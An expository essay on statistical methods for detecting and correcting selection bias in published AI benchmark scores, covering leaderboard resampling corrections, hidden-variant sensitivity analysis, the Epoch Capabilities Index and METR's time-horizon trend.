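Statisticians in medicine and psychology have several methods for estimating what a biased set of published results would show without the bias. Most of these methods are meant for many separate studies of one effect, each with its own participants and standard error. Benchmark scores rarely have that structure, so the standard methods mostly fail on them, but researchers have adapted a few to leaderboards.

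### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Estimates from small studies vary more than those from large ones, so the points form an upside-down funnel, which should be roughly symmetrical if nobody has withheld results. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, part of the wide end is empty, and the remaining small studies show larger effects on average than the large ones.

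Egger's test checks for this pattern with a regression. *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates* gives one version:

Y_i = β₀ + β₁s_i + u_i + e_i

Here Y_i is the effect in study i, s_i is its standard error, u_i is the real difference between that study and the others, and e_i is sampling error. A slope β₁ well away from zero means small studies differ systematically from large ones. Publication bias is one possible reason, but the small studies may also have tested a different treatment or sicker patients.

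PET-PEESE, a method from the economists Stanley and Doucouliagos, uses the same regression to correct for publication bias. An infinitely large study would have a standard error of zero, and selection would not bias its estimate, so the intercept β₀ estimates the effect without publication bias. This precision-effect test, or PET, tends to overcorrect when the effect is real, so if it detects an effect, researchers then run PEESE, which replaces s_i with s_i² in the regression.

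Medical researchers already apply Egger's test to studies of AI models. *Machine learning in the prediction of post-stroke cognitive impairment* combined 21 studies and found clear asymmetry in the validation results (p = 0.005), which suggests that less accurate models went unpublished. But the test needs a fair number of studies. *Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions for Improving eHealth Literacy Among Patients* gives ten studies as the minimum for a funnel plot and warns that Egger's test could easily have missed bias in its own six trials.

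A popular benchmark has many results, but they all come from the same questions. Papers often omit standard errors. An analyst can calculate the part of the standard error due to the choice of questions, but it depends only on the score and the number of questions. On a 500-question test, it is 1.79 points at a score of 80% and 1.34 points at 90%. PET would extend a line through these two results to a standard error of zero, giving a corrected score of 120%, which is impossible, even if both scores were reported honestly.

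*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 psychology studies, had a milder version of this problem because its effect sizes and standard errors were also linked. It repeated the regression with 1/N, where N is the sample size, in place of the standard error. This would not work on a single benchmark, because N is the same for every model and the regression needs a predictor that varies.

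An analyst could pool several benchmarks to get tests of different lengths, but the tests would no longer measure a common effect. A short olympiad exam is harder than a long general-knowledge quiz, so scores would differ between them even if developers published every result. *Vitamin B12 deficiency in metformin-treated adults with type 2 diabetes mellitus* warns that when results are percentages, funnel-plot asymmetry can come from differences in study size, methods and the true percentage. Across its 19 studies, Egger's test found significant asymmetry (p = 0.03), but a rank-based test did not (p = 0.21).

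### P-curves and selection models

The psychologists Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced the p-curve, which is the distribution of published p-values below 0.05. Because it uses only significant results, it doesn't matter how many insignificant ones are missing. If there is no real effect, the p-values are spread evenly and a fifth of them fall below 0.01, compared with about 74% if there is a real effect that each study had an 80% chance of detecting. A cluster of values just under 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

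The p-curve requires p-values and a convention of publishing results at the 5% level, and benchmark research has little of either. An analyst could calculate p-values from question-by-question results, but the curve still would not show how inflated a record score is. Comparisons between models a generation apart would nearly all give tiny p-values, which would confirm only that newer models are better. Comparisons between neighbours on a crowded leaderboard would rarely give p-values below 0.05.

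Selection models instead estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. Suppose a literature contains 40 results just above the threshold for significance and 10 just below it. Without selection the two counts should be similar, so nonsignificant results seem to be published about a quarter as often. An analyst can then give each published nonsignificant result about four times the weight. In general, if f(z) is the distribution of all results and w(z) is the chance of publishing a result z, the published results follow a distribution proportional to w(z)·f(z).

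The economists Andrews and Kasy showed that researchers can estimate w(z) from a set of replications, or from the published studies alone if the true effects are unrelated to the studies' standard errors.

The method that uses published studies alone is hard to apply to benchmarks because there is no fixed threshold for publishing a score. A score of 75% may be worth announcing in January but not in June, after a rival has reached 80%. The developer's decision also depends on price, speed and the timing of the launch. Replications are more promising because released models are easy to retest. The average gap between announced scores and reruns with the same settings measures how much of the overstatement came from lucky runs, and researchers can calculate it without modeling how developers decide what to publish. However, it cannot include unreleased models.

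### Correcting accuracy for sample size

A selection model works better when many teams attempt the same prediction problem with different amounts of data. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) studied fields of this kind, mainly the diagnosis of brain disorders from scans or speech. In published studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, accuracy falls as the number of patients rises, even though more data should improve a model's accuracy or at least not reduce it.

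Saidi and colleagues attribute this to two biases that are largest in small studies. Teams fit their models to the test data, and they mostly publish when the accuracy is high. The formula for the accuracy a team obtains with n patients is

y = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + noise

A is the accuracy that unlimited data would allow. The term αn^β is negative and shrinks as n grows, since it represents the cost of having too little data. ζ/√n is the gain from overfitting, and the noise has a standard deviation of c/√n. The team publishes only if y exceeds a threshold γ, which can change with n. If μ is the average of y before this selection, the average published accuracy is

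μ + (c/√n)·φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)), where t = (γ − μ)/(c/√n)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of t. The added term is large when most results are below the threshold and close to zero when nearly all of them are above it.

In one of the paper's simulated fields, A is 0.78, α is −1.24, β is −0.76, ζ is 0.45 and c is 0.5. Suppose that teams with 100 patients publish only accuracies above 80%, and teams with 1,000 patients publish those above 75%. The averages are then:

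| | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| With overfitting | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| With overfitting, published results only | 83.6% | 78.8% |

True accuracy rises by 3 points with more data, but published accuracy falls by almost 5.

Saidi and colleagues work backwards from published accuracies, looking for the values of A, α, β, ζ and c that best reproduce their average and spread at each sample size. They don't know the threshold, so they use the lowest accuracy published by studies of similar size. They tested the method on simulated teams that selected their input variables using all the data, including the test data, and then reported only high accuracies. The estimated curve came close to the true one.

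They then applied it to real studies based on brain scans and compared the estimated limit A with a later, larger study:

| Diagnosis | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study's sample size | Later study's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 85,721 | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 1,100 | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 1,026 | 75% |

Two of the three large studies fall inside their intervals, but the intervals are 11 to 13 points wide, so this is a lenient test. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the model in the autism study could still improve, but it is at least as plausible that the correction removed too little of the bias.

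Missing studies do not always matter this much. *Machine Listening for OSA Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect sleep apnoea, recalculated its estimate of overall accuracy under four assumptions about which studies go unpublished, with up to 60% of studies missing. The estimate barely changed.

Saidi and colleagues' method suits claims that AI can diagnose a disease, but it cannot correct a chart of record benchmark scores. The method relies on studies of the same problem with different sample sizes. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, and models improve from year to year for reasons the method does not account for.

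### Resampling the tasks

Some leaderboards publish a record of which tasks each model solved. Xu and colleagues use these records to estimate how much luck contributes to the top score:

1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.
2. Draw m rows at random, allowing repeats. For N tasks, m is N^0.9, rounded down, so 500 tasks give 268 rows.
3. Find the model with the best score on the drawn rows, and subtract its score on the full table from its score on those rows.
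4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
5. Multiply by √(m/N), which is 0.73 for 500 tasks, because a short test is noisier than the full one.

The full table represents the models' true abilities, and each draw represents a benchmark that somebody might have built. Because the procedure draws whole rows, every model is scored on the same tasks in each draw, which preserves the chance variation their scores share.

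The draws are shorter than the benchmark because the leaders' margins in the full table are partly luck. In a full-length draw of 500 rows, a model that leads by luck would win too often, and the procedure would treat its lead as real. Shorter draws add enough noise for close competitors to change places. Xu and colleagues checked this in a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Full-length draws removed 68% of this bias, and shorter draws removed 85%.

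On the real SWE-bench Verified, the top-scoring system in a draw scores about 1.5 points higher on the drawn rows than on all 500 rows, so the adjustment for first place is 1.12 points. Because two systems are tied for first at 79.2%, Xu and colleagues average the adjustments for first and second place, which gives an adjustment of 0.90 points and a corrected score of 78.3%.

They applied the procedure to 14 benchmarks, and the adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Here are ten of them:

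| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 69.8 | 1.90 | 4 of 81 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 of 14 |
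| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 of 173 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 4 of 14 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8 | 0.53 | 3 of 208 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 of 7 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 of 63 |

The leading group contains the models that the draws cannot clearly separate from the leader. On SWE-bench Verified, the tied leaders win 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model wins 26.4%. The two shortest tests have the largest adjustments, but the leader's margin also affects the size of the adjustment. The retail and telecom tests both have 114 tasks, yet the telecom adjustment is far smaller because the telecom leader is well ahead of the other models.

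Of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025, seven were smaller than 0.90 points. Increases this small are weak evidence that the new leader is better than the previous one. They don't show that the seven records were false, because luck inflated the old record too, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The estimate of the year's total progress is much more secure. The median increase was 0.8 points, so at least seven of the 13 increases were 0.8 points or more, and the record rose by at least 5.6 points. Even if the inflation had grown from zero to 0.90 points during the year, it would explain no more than about a sixth of the rise. To measure the slope error properly, an analyst would also have to run the procedure on old copies of the leaderboard.

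Xu and colleagues also tested the correction on real data. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, but more than 3 points of error remained on LiveBench's instruction-following test.

The correction is also less accurate for any particular winner than on average. In the simulation, the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because nobody can tell whether a given winner was unusually lucky. When one model is far ahead, the procedure subtracts slightly too much. The result also depends on the length of the draws, m. Setting m to N^0.4 instead of N^0.9 raises the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 to 1.91 points. The adjustment is therefore only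 a rough figure of one or two points.

Zrnic and Fithian give a range for the winner's true score instead of a single correction. Their method starts with a margin of error wide enough to cover every candidate at once, then narrows it by dropping candidates too far behind to have had a realistic chance of winning. For a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks, a simple version gives a margin of ±6.6 points if all 173 entries are in contention, ±5.5 points if only 20 are, and the usual ±3.6 points if the winner has no close rival. These margins are much larger than Xu and colleagues' adjustment because they also cover the luck that all the models share.

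### How many hidden variants a claim can survive

Xu and colleagues' table has columns only for published entries, so their correction cannot account for versions that a developer tested privately. Rosenthal faced a similar problem with unpublished studies and proposed the fail-safe number, which is the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a finding.

To calculate it, the analyst converts each of k published studies into a z-score, its effect divided by its standard error. Together, the studies have a z-score of Σz/√k. Adding X unpublished studies that average zero leaves the sum unchanged but increases the denominator to √(k + X). The combined result stops being significant, on a one-sided 5% test, when

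X = (Σz)²/2.706 − k

Ten studies with z-scores of 2 have a fail-safe N of 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal considered a finding safe if this number exceeded 5k + 10, where k is the number of studies. The threshold here is 60.

A weakness of the fail-safe N formula is that it assumes the missing studies average zero effect. If researchers publish the positive results and withhold the rest, the missing studies will average less than zero, and fewer of them would be needed to overturn the finding. The formula also fits leaderboards badly, because nobody averages a company's entries, so adding a poor hidden variant would not lower the published score.

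*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) adapts Rosenthal's idea to calculate how many variants a company could have tried in private before its lead over a particular rival stopped being convincing. A lead counts as convincing if it would arise less than 5% of the time when none of the company's variants is truly better than the rival. Such a lead is most likely to arise by luck when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, because weaker variants are less likely to get a high score by chance.

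The simplest version requires only division. If one such variant has a probability p of getting a lead this large by luck, the probability that at least one of k variants does so is at most k × p. The lead therefore survives up to 0.05/p variants, however similar or different they are. On a 500-question test with scores near 80% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' errors, this gives:

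| Lead (points) | Hidden variants it survives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 6 | About 125 |
| 10 | About 4 million |

Luck among hidden variants can easily explain a lead of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 10.

The limit is too strict when the variants share some of their luck, so Yang and Chen also calculate the exact probability for variants with a given correlation. If ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant and the rival, the correlation between two variants' leads over the rival is

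r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w)/(2(1 − ρ_b))

The probability that at least one of k equally good variants reaches a z-score of z is then the average, over a standard normal draw H, of

1 − Φ((z − √r·H)/√(1 − r))^k

H is the luck the leads share. Given H, the remaining luck is independent across variants, so the kth power is the probability that all k fall short of z.

### A worked case

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, now retired, ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. In its first version, the top model led the nearest model from another developer by about 1.05 points, with a standard error of 0.40 points, which gives a z-score of 2.61 (calculated before rounding). A single variant no better than its rival would have a probability of about 0.0045 of reaching that z-score by luck. Dividing 0.05 by 0.0045 gives 11, so the lead is still significant at the 5% level if the developer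 tried 11 hidden variants, however they were related. If the developer had tried 27, the number that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta on another leaderboard, the probability of such a lead arising by luck could be as high as 12%, and the lead would not be convincing.

Now suppose that the variants' scores correlate at 0.56 or more. The correlation with the rival is 0.567, so r is 1 − 0.44/0.866, or 0.49, and the exact formula raises the limit from 11 variants to 17. Yang and Chen also make a stricter calculation, because they estimated the standard error and ρ_b from the winner's own published results, and selection may have affected those too. It lowers the limit to 8. The full curve depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

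| Lowest correlation between variants | Variants survived | Variants survived, stricter calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

Nobody outside the company knows which row applies. To estimate realistic values, Yang and Chen trained six families of variants. The typical correlation was between 0.42 and 0.58 in the five families they fine-tuned on example answers, and 0.81 in the sixth, which they trained on people's or models' preferences between answers.

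Yang and Chen also found that pooling questions across benchmarks, the obvious way to measure the correlation, can give a badly wrong estimate. In one family, pooling all the questions from two benchmarks gave 0.90, but the correlation between the average scores that determine the ranking was only 0.46. The pooled figure mostly reflected MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. The average weights both benchmarks equally, so 91% of its noise came from GSM8K, which has only 1,319 questions and on which the variants agreed less. Resampling whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions raised the correlation to 0.92. The right value therefore depends on whether a new version of MMLU would keep the same subjects.

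On Chatbot Arena, where variants face different voters, Yang and Chen measured a correlation close to zero.

### Most neighbours are too close to rank

Yang and Chen examined all 394 pairs of adjacent entries from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant even if the developer had tested only one model. The median z-score was 0.17. Of the three significant leads, only one (z = 3.26) still passed the simple k × p test with 27 variants.

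Ordinary noise is therefore large enough to explain most of the leads claimed on that leaderboard, without hidden variants. But with 395 models on one scale, neighbouring scores are bound to be close, and a lead that is not significant may still be real. The audit covers only adjacent entries, so it gives no reason to doubt that the best models were better than those a hundred places below them, and trend estimates rely on those larger gaps.

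The second version of the leaderboard had a clearer case, in which the fourth-placed model led the one just below it with a z-score of 3.01. This lead held in every calculation Yang and Chen tried that allowed for 27 hidden variants and used a correlation of 0.56.

### Errors that no correction can repair

None of these methods removes contamination. Suppose a model passes 30 of 500 tasks only because it memorized the answers, so its score is 6 points too high. About 16 rows in each draw of 268 will come from those 30 tasks, so its score on the drawn rows will also be about 6 points too high. Xu and colleagues' procedure subtracts one score from the other, so the contamination cancels out and the adjustment does not correct for it.

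Outsiders also cannot recover the number of attempts from the published scores. Yang and Chen's curve gives the number of variants a developer could have tried with the claim still holding, not the number the developer did try. Public submissions are a poor guide to that number. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 1,663 organizations made 10,019 submissions, and 3.2% of the organizations submitted at least 27 models, but the leaderboard did not record private tests.

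Tuning variants on the leaderboard's feedback causes a deeper problem, because the k × p limit holds only for variants fixed before testing. Blum and Hardt's attack uses random answers to build an entry that scores about 57% on 4,000 yes-or-no questions, almost nine standard errors above chance. The entry has no skill, but by the calculation above, its lead would remain significant after correcting for more hidden variants than anyone could run.

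Yang and Chen exclude variants of this kind from their guarantee. They suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they considered and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. The number alone would not prove that feedback had no influence on the list.

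## How the main progress trends hold up

The two best-known measures of AI progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI builds the ECI from scores on many benchmarks, including some scores reported by other organizations, while METR runs every test in its series itself. Comparing the two is one of the few ways to check whether selective reporting has changed the slope of the overall trend.

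### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

Exam designers use item-response theory to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the same answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

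C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b is larger when scores on the benchmark rise faster with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and the first has a difficulty of 1. Model X scores 50% on the first, so its capability is 1. Model Y scores 88% on the first, so its capability is 2. Y also scores 50% on the second, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model Z is tested only on the second and scores 88%, so its capability is 3. X and Z can be compared even though they share no benchmark, because Y was tested on both.

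Real scores never fit the equation exactly, so the researchers choose the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time.

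### Where the scores come from

The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself with a consistent set-up, including those for FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It collected others, such as those for MMLU, from external sources, which generally did not give every model the same scaffold. Developers' choices about what to announce can affect only this second group. An analyst could measure the effect of those choices by fitting the index to each group separately and comparing the slopes.

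Many recent models have several effort settings, and so several scores on the same benchmark. Keeping the best score is reasonable if the aim is to measure a model's best performance, but it also selects for scores that are high by chance. Suppose a model's true score on a 200-question test is 80% at each of four settings, and the errors in its measured scores have a correlation of 0.5. The best of the four scores will then be about 2 points too high on average. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, this raises the capability estimate by 0.06 units, or one to two months of progress at the pace the paper reports. Older models often had only one setting, so keeping the best score favours newer ones. If the bias built up over three years, it would make the trend about 4% too steep.

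The extra computing time matters more than the luck. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.24 on *SLR-Eval* at medium effort and 0.45 at maximum effort. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that gap would equal about ten months of progress. If an analyst picks the best setting separately for each benchmark, the resulting capability estimate may describe a mixture of settings that no user could run at once.

### Missing scores

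The 1,324 scores cover only 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Many of the gaps are harmless, such as GPT-2's missing score on FrontierMath, which the equation already predicts would be near zero. However, such gaps make the comparison between old and new models depend on the few benchmarks that link them.

Missing scores cause bias when they are left out because they were disappointing. Suppose a model's results on eight benchmarks scatter around the equation's predictions with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its developer publishes only the four that exceed their predictions by the most. Those four are about 3.6 points too high on average. For a model that scores around 70% on benchmarks with a slope of 2, this adds about two months of apparent progress.

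If every developer had always done the same, the fit would either slightly underestimate the benchmarks' difficulty or raise every model's estimate equally, and the slope of the trend would not change.

The researchers also drop models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. This probably removes many obscure models, but they report very similar results with other cut-offs.

### The ECI's rate of progress

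The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort scores 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the units for its public index. In the data that Gringras and Salahshoor used, the best score on that index rose by about 12.5 points a year.

A single number describes most models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that uses images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects both the ranking of models and the slope of the trend. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

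The paper's simulations test whether the method can detect a sudden speed-up. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations of steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If someone initially thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method never misses a real one, a detection should raise their confidence only to about 72%.

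The best fit to the real data has a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the twofold increase that the researchers required for an alarm.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's estimate has two stages. Its task suite contains about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. In the first stage, METR fits a curve for each model:

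p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the model should succeed at about 75% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), or about 70 minutes.

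In the second stage, METR fits a straight line to ln h against release date. If the line's slope is b per year, the doubling time is (ln 2)/b years.

The original series gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, puts the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the difference probably comes from the period covered, because the trend had already steepened by around the time the newer data begin.

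METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the earlier plot showed a doubling every four months and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The conversions below therefore use a doubling time of four months.

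### One tester for every model

A developer cannot raise its model's time horizon by announcing only the best run, because METR does the testing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold for the new model on a small set of practice tasks, then test the model on a separate, larger set, with six runs per task. Bajgar and colleagues recommend this separation as the remedy for selection bias. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens.

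METR publishes an estimate whenever the model is public and METR's staff trust the number, so a disappointing result should be as likely to appear as a good one. But METR does not test every model. It gives priority to tests that help assess the risk from autonomous AI, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. If one of these would have set a record, the line tracking record time horizons is too low for a while.

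The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. The tasks can be scored automatically and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and companies can train models on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, and suggests that many of those were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably by training on such contests, without seeing METR's tasks.

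For the November update, METR added longer, more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, so a time horizon measured on coding tasks should not be taken as a measure of research ability.

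### Different curves through the same results

Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR, tested other ways of analysing the same runs in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and so depended most on the few long tasks. The table converts each change into months, using the rule that a ratio r is worth log₂ r doublings:

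| Analysis | 50% horizon | Months of progress below the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 h | – |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h | 1.7 |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes unexpectedly shortens its 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. Without those failures, the 50% horizon falls but the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

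The drop on private tasks could suggest contamination, since prompts and solutions are public for about 15% of the suite. However, the drop came mostly from four long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is generally strong at that kind of work. Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

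Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for the same model as 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the lower end is nearly five months of progress below the central estimate of 12 hours, and the upper end is almost ten months above it. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate literally. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite.

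These corrections change the trend's slope as well as its level, because they mostly affect the newest models. For example, a mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 had lengthened recent models' horizons more than earlier models'. Still, one inflated point has a limited effect on a fitted line. Suppose seven record models came out four months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. If the last model's true horizon is 36% shorter than published, as in the table's third row, the fitted doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.3.

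### Tasks between two and thirty minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

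The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. An AI system that can do three-minute tasks can therefore nearly do 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold step, takes a much larger improvement. To check that the bend was not just a better fit to old data, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on families of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their two new models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures.

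Time horizons changed most for six systems in the 2-to-15-minute range, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed, and the researchers do not dispute the exponential trend.

A flat stretch like this can make steady progress look as if it is accelerating. If ability rises steadily, the horizon grows slowly up to two minutes, grows quickly through the flat part and then slows down again. METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the systems' ability directly and rescaled it, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Nobody knows whether there is another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, where future models will be measured.

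The same study shows why extra runs add little. If runs of one system on one task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A system usually either can do a task or cannot, so METR needs more tasks to make its estimates much more precise.

### Errors in the human times

A time horizon also depends on how long people took to do the tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Such estimates are rough, with 80% falling within a factor of four of the true time, according to Barry's analysis. A comment on a separate reanalysis suggests that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

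ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through both stages of the fit. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons moved much more:

| Change | Effect on horizons | In months, if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer | 1.4–2.2 |
| A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4.8 |

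At the older doubling time of seven months, the factor of 2.3 would correspond to 8.4 months of progress. This factor hardly affects the slope because it changes every horizon by the same proportion.

For most forecasts, this level error matters more than the slope error. The factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts a date four years away by about the same amount, but shifts a date one year away by only about five weeks.

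METR could have underestimated the slope of its trend if it gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would have finished faster than typical professionals, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, METR would measure only five doublings when horizons really doubled six times. A true doubling time of four months would then look like 4.8 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

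### Several trends fit the same horizons

Even accurate horizons would leave the shape of the trend uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. In one, ability rises in a straight line, which means that horizons grow exponentially. Two others allow growth to speed up, and the fourth levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, but they give different forecasts for the 50% horizon:

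| Curve for ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The first and third rows differ by ten months for the nearer threshold and 31 months for the farther one, so for long forecasts the choice of curve matters more than any of the corrections above. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

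METR staff replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier years badly. Moss then added the older models and again found little difference in fit, though the early models create a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve follows well. METR had compared curves itself, using models released up to March 2025. It ruled out a straight line for the horizons themselves and a curve that shoots up to infinity, and favoured an exponential, but could not tell whether the exponential has since become steeper.

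The 80% horizon is even less certain. Moss argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty and METR's model doesn't account for this. METR staff replied that they fit their curve to all the tasks at each length, so it already reflects the hard ones. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but still considered the 80% horizons poorly determined. A statistician who had built a similar model for METR got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For one recent AI model, METR's estimate was 42 minutes and Moss's was five. An error that large in the level of the horizon would equal about a year of progress.

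### What the two series agree on

The ECI and METR's series can be compared directly through the models they share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, better than most single benchmarks do (the median is 0.62). The conversion is

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

so a gain of 0.55 units a year makes horizons 7.6 times as long, which is a doubling about every four months.

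This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Any two measures that rise over time will correlate. The researchers also fitted the number 3.69 to METR's data, so it would compensate for a constant error in the ECI's slope. If selective reporting had made the index rise 20% too fast every year, the fitted number would be smaller, and the converted doubling time would still be about four months.

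Changes of pace are a better test, because the ratio between an earlier and a later slope does not depend on the conversion:

| Series | Before the 2024 break | After it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, units a year | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| ECI, converted to a doubling time | 6.4 months | 3.3 months | 1.95 |
| METR, doubling time | 7 months | 4 months | 1.75 |

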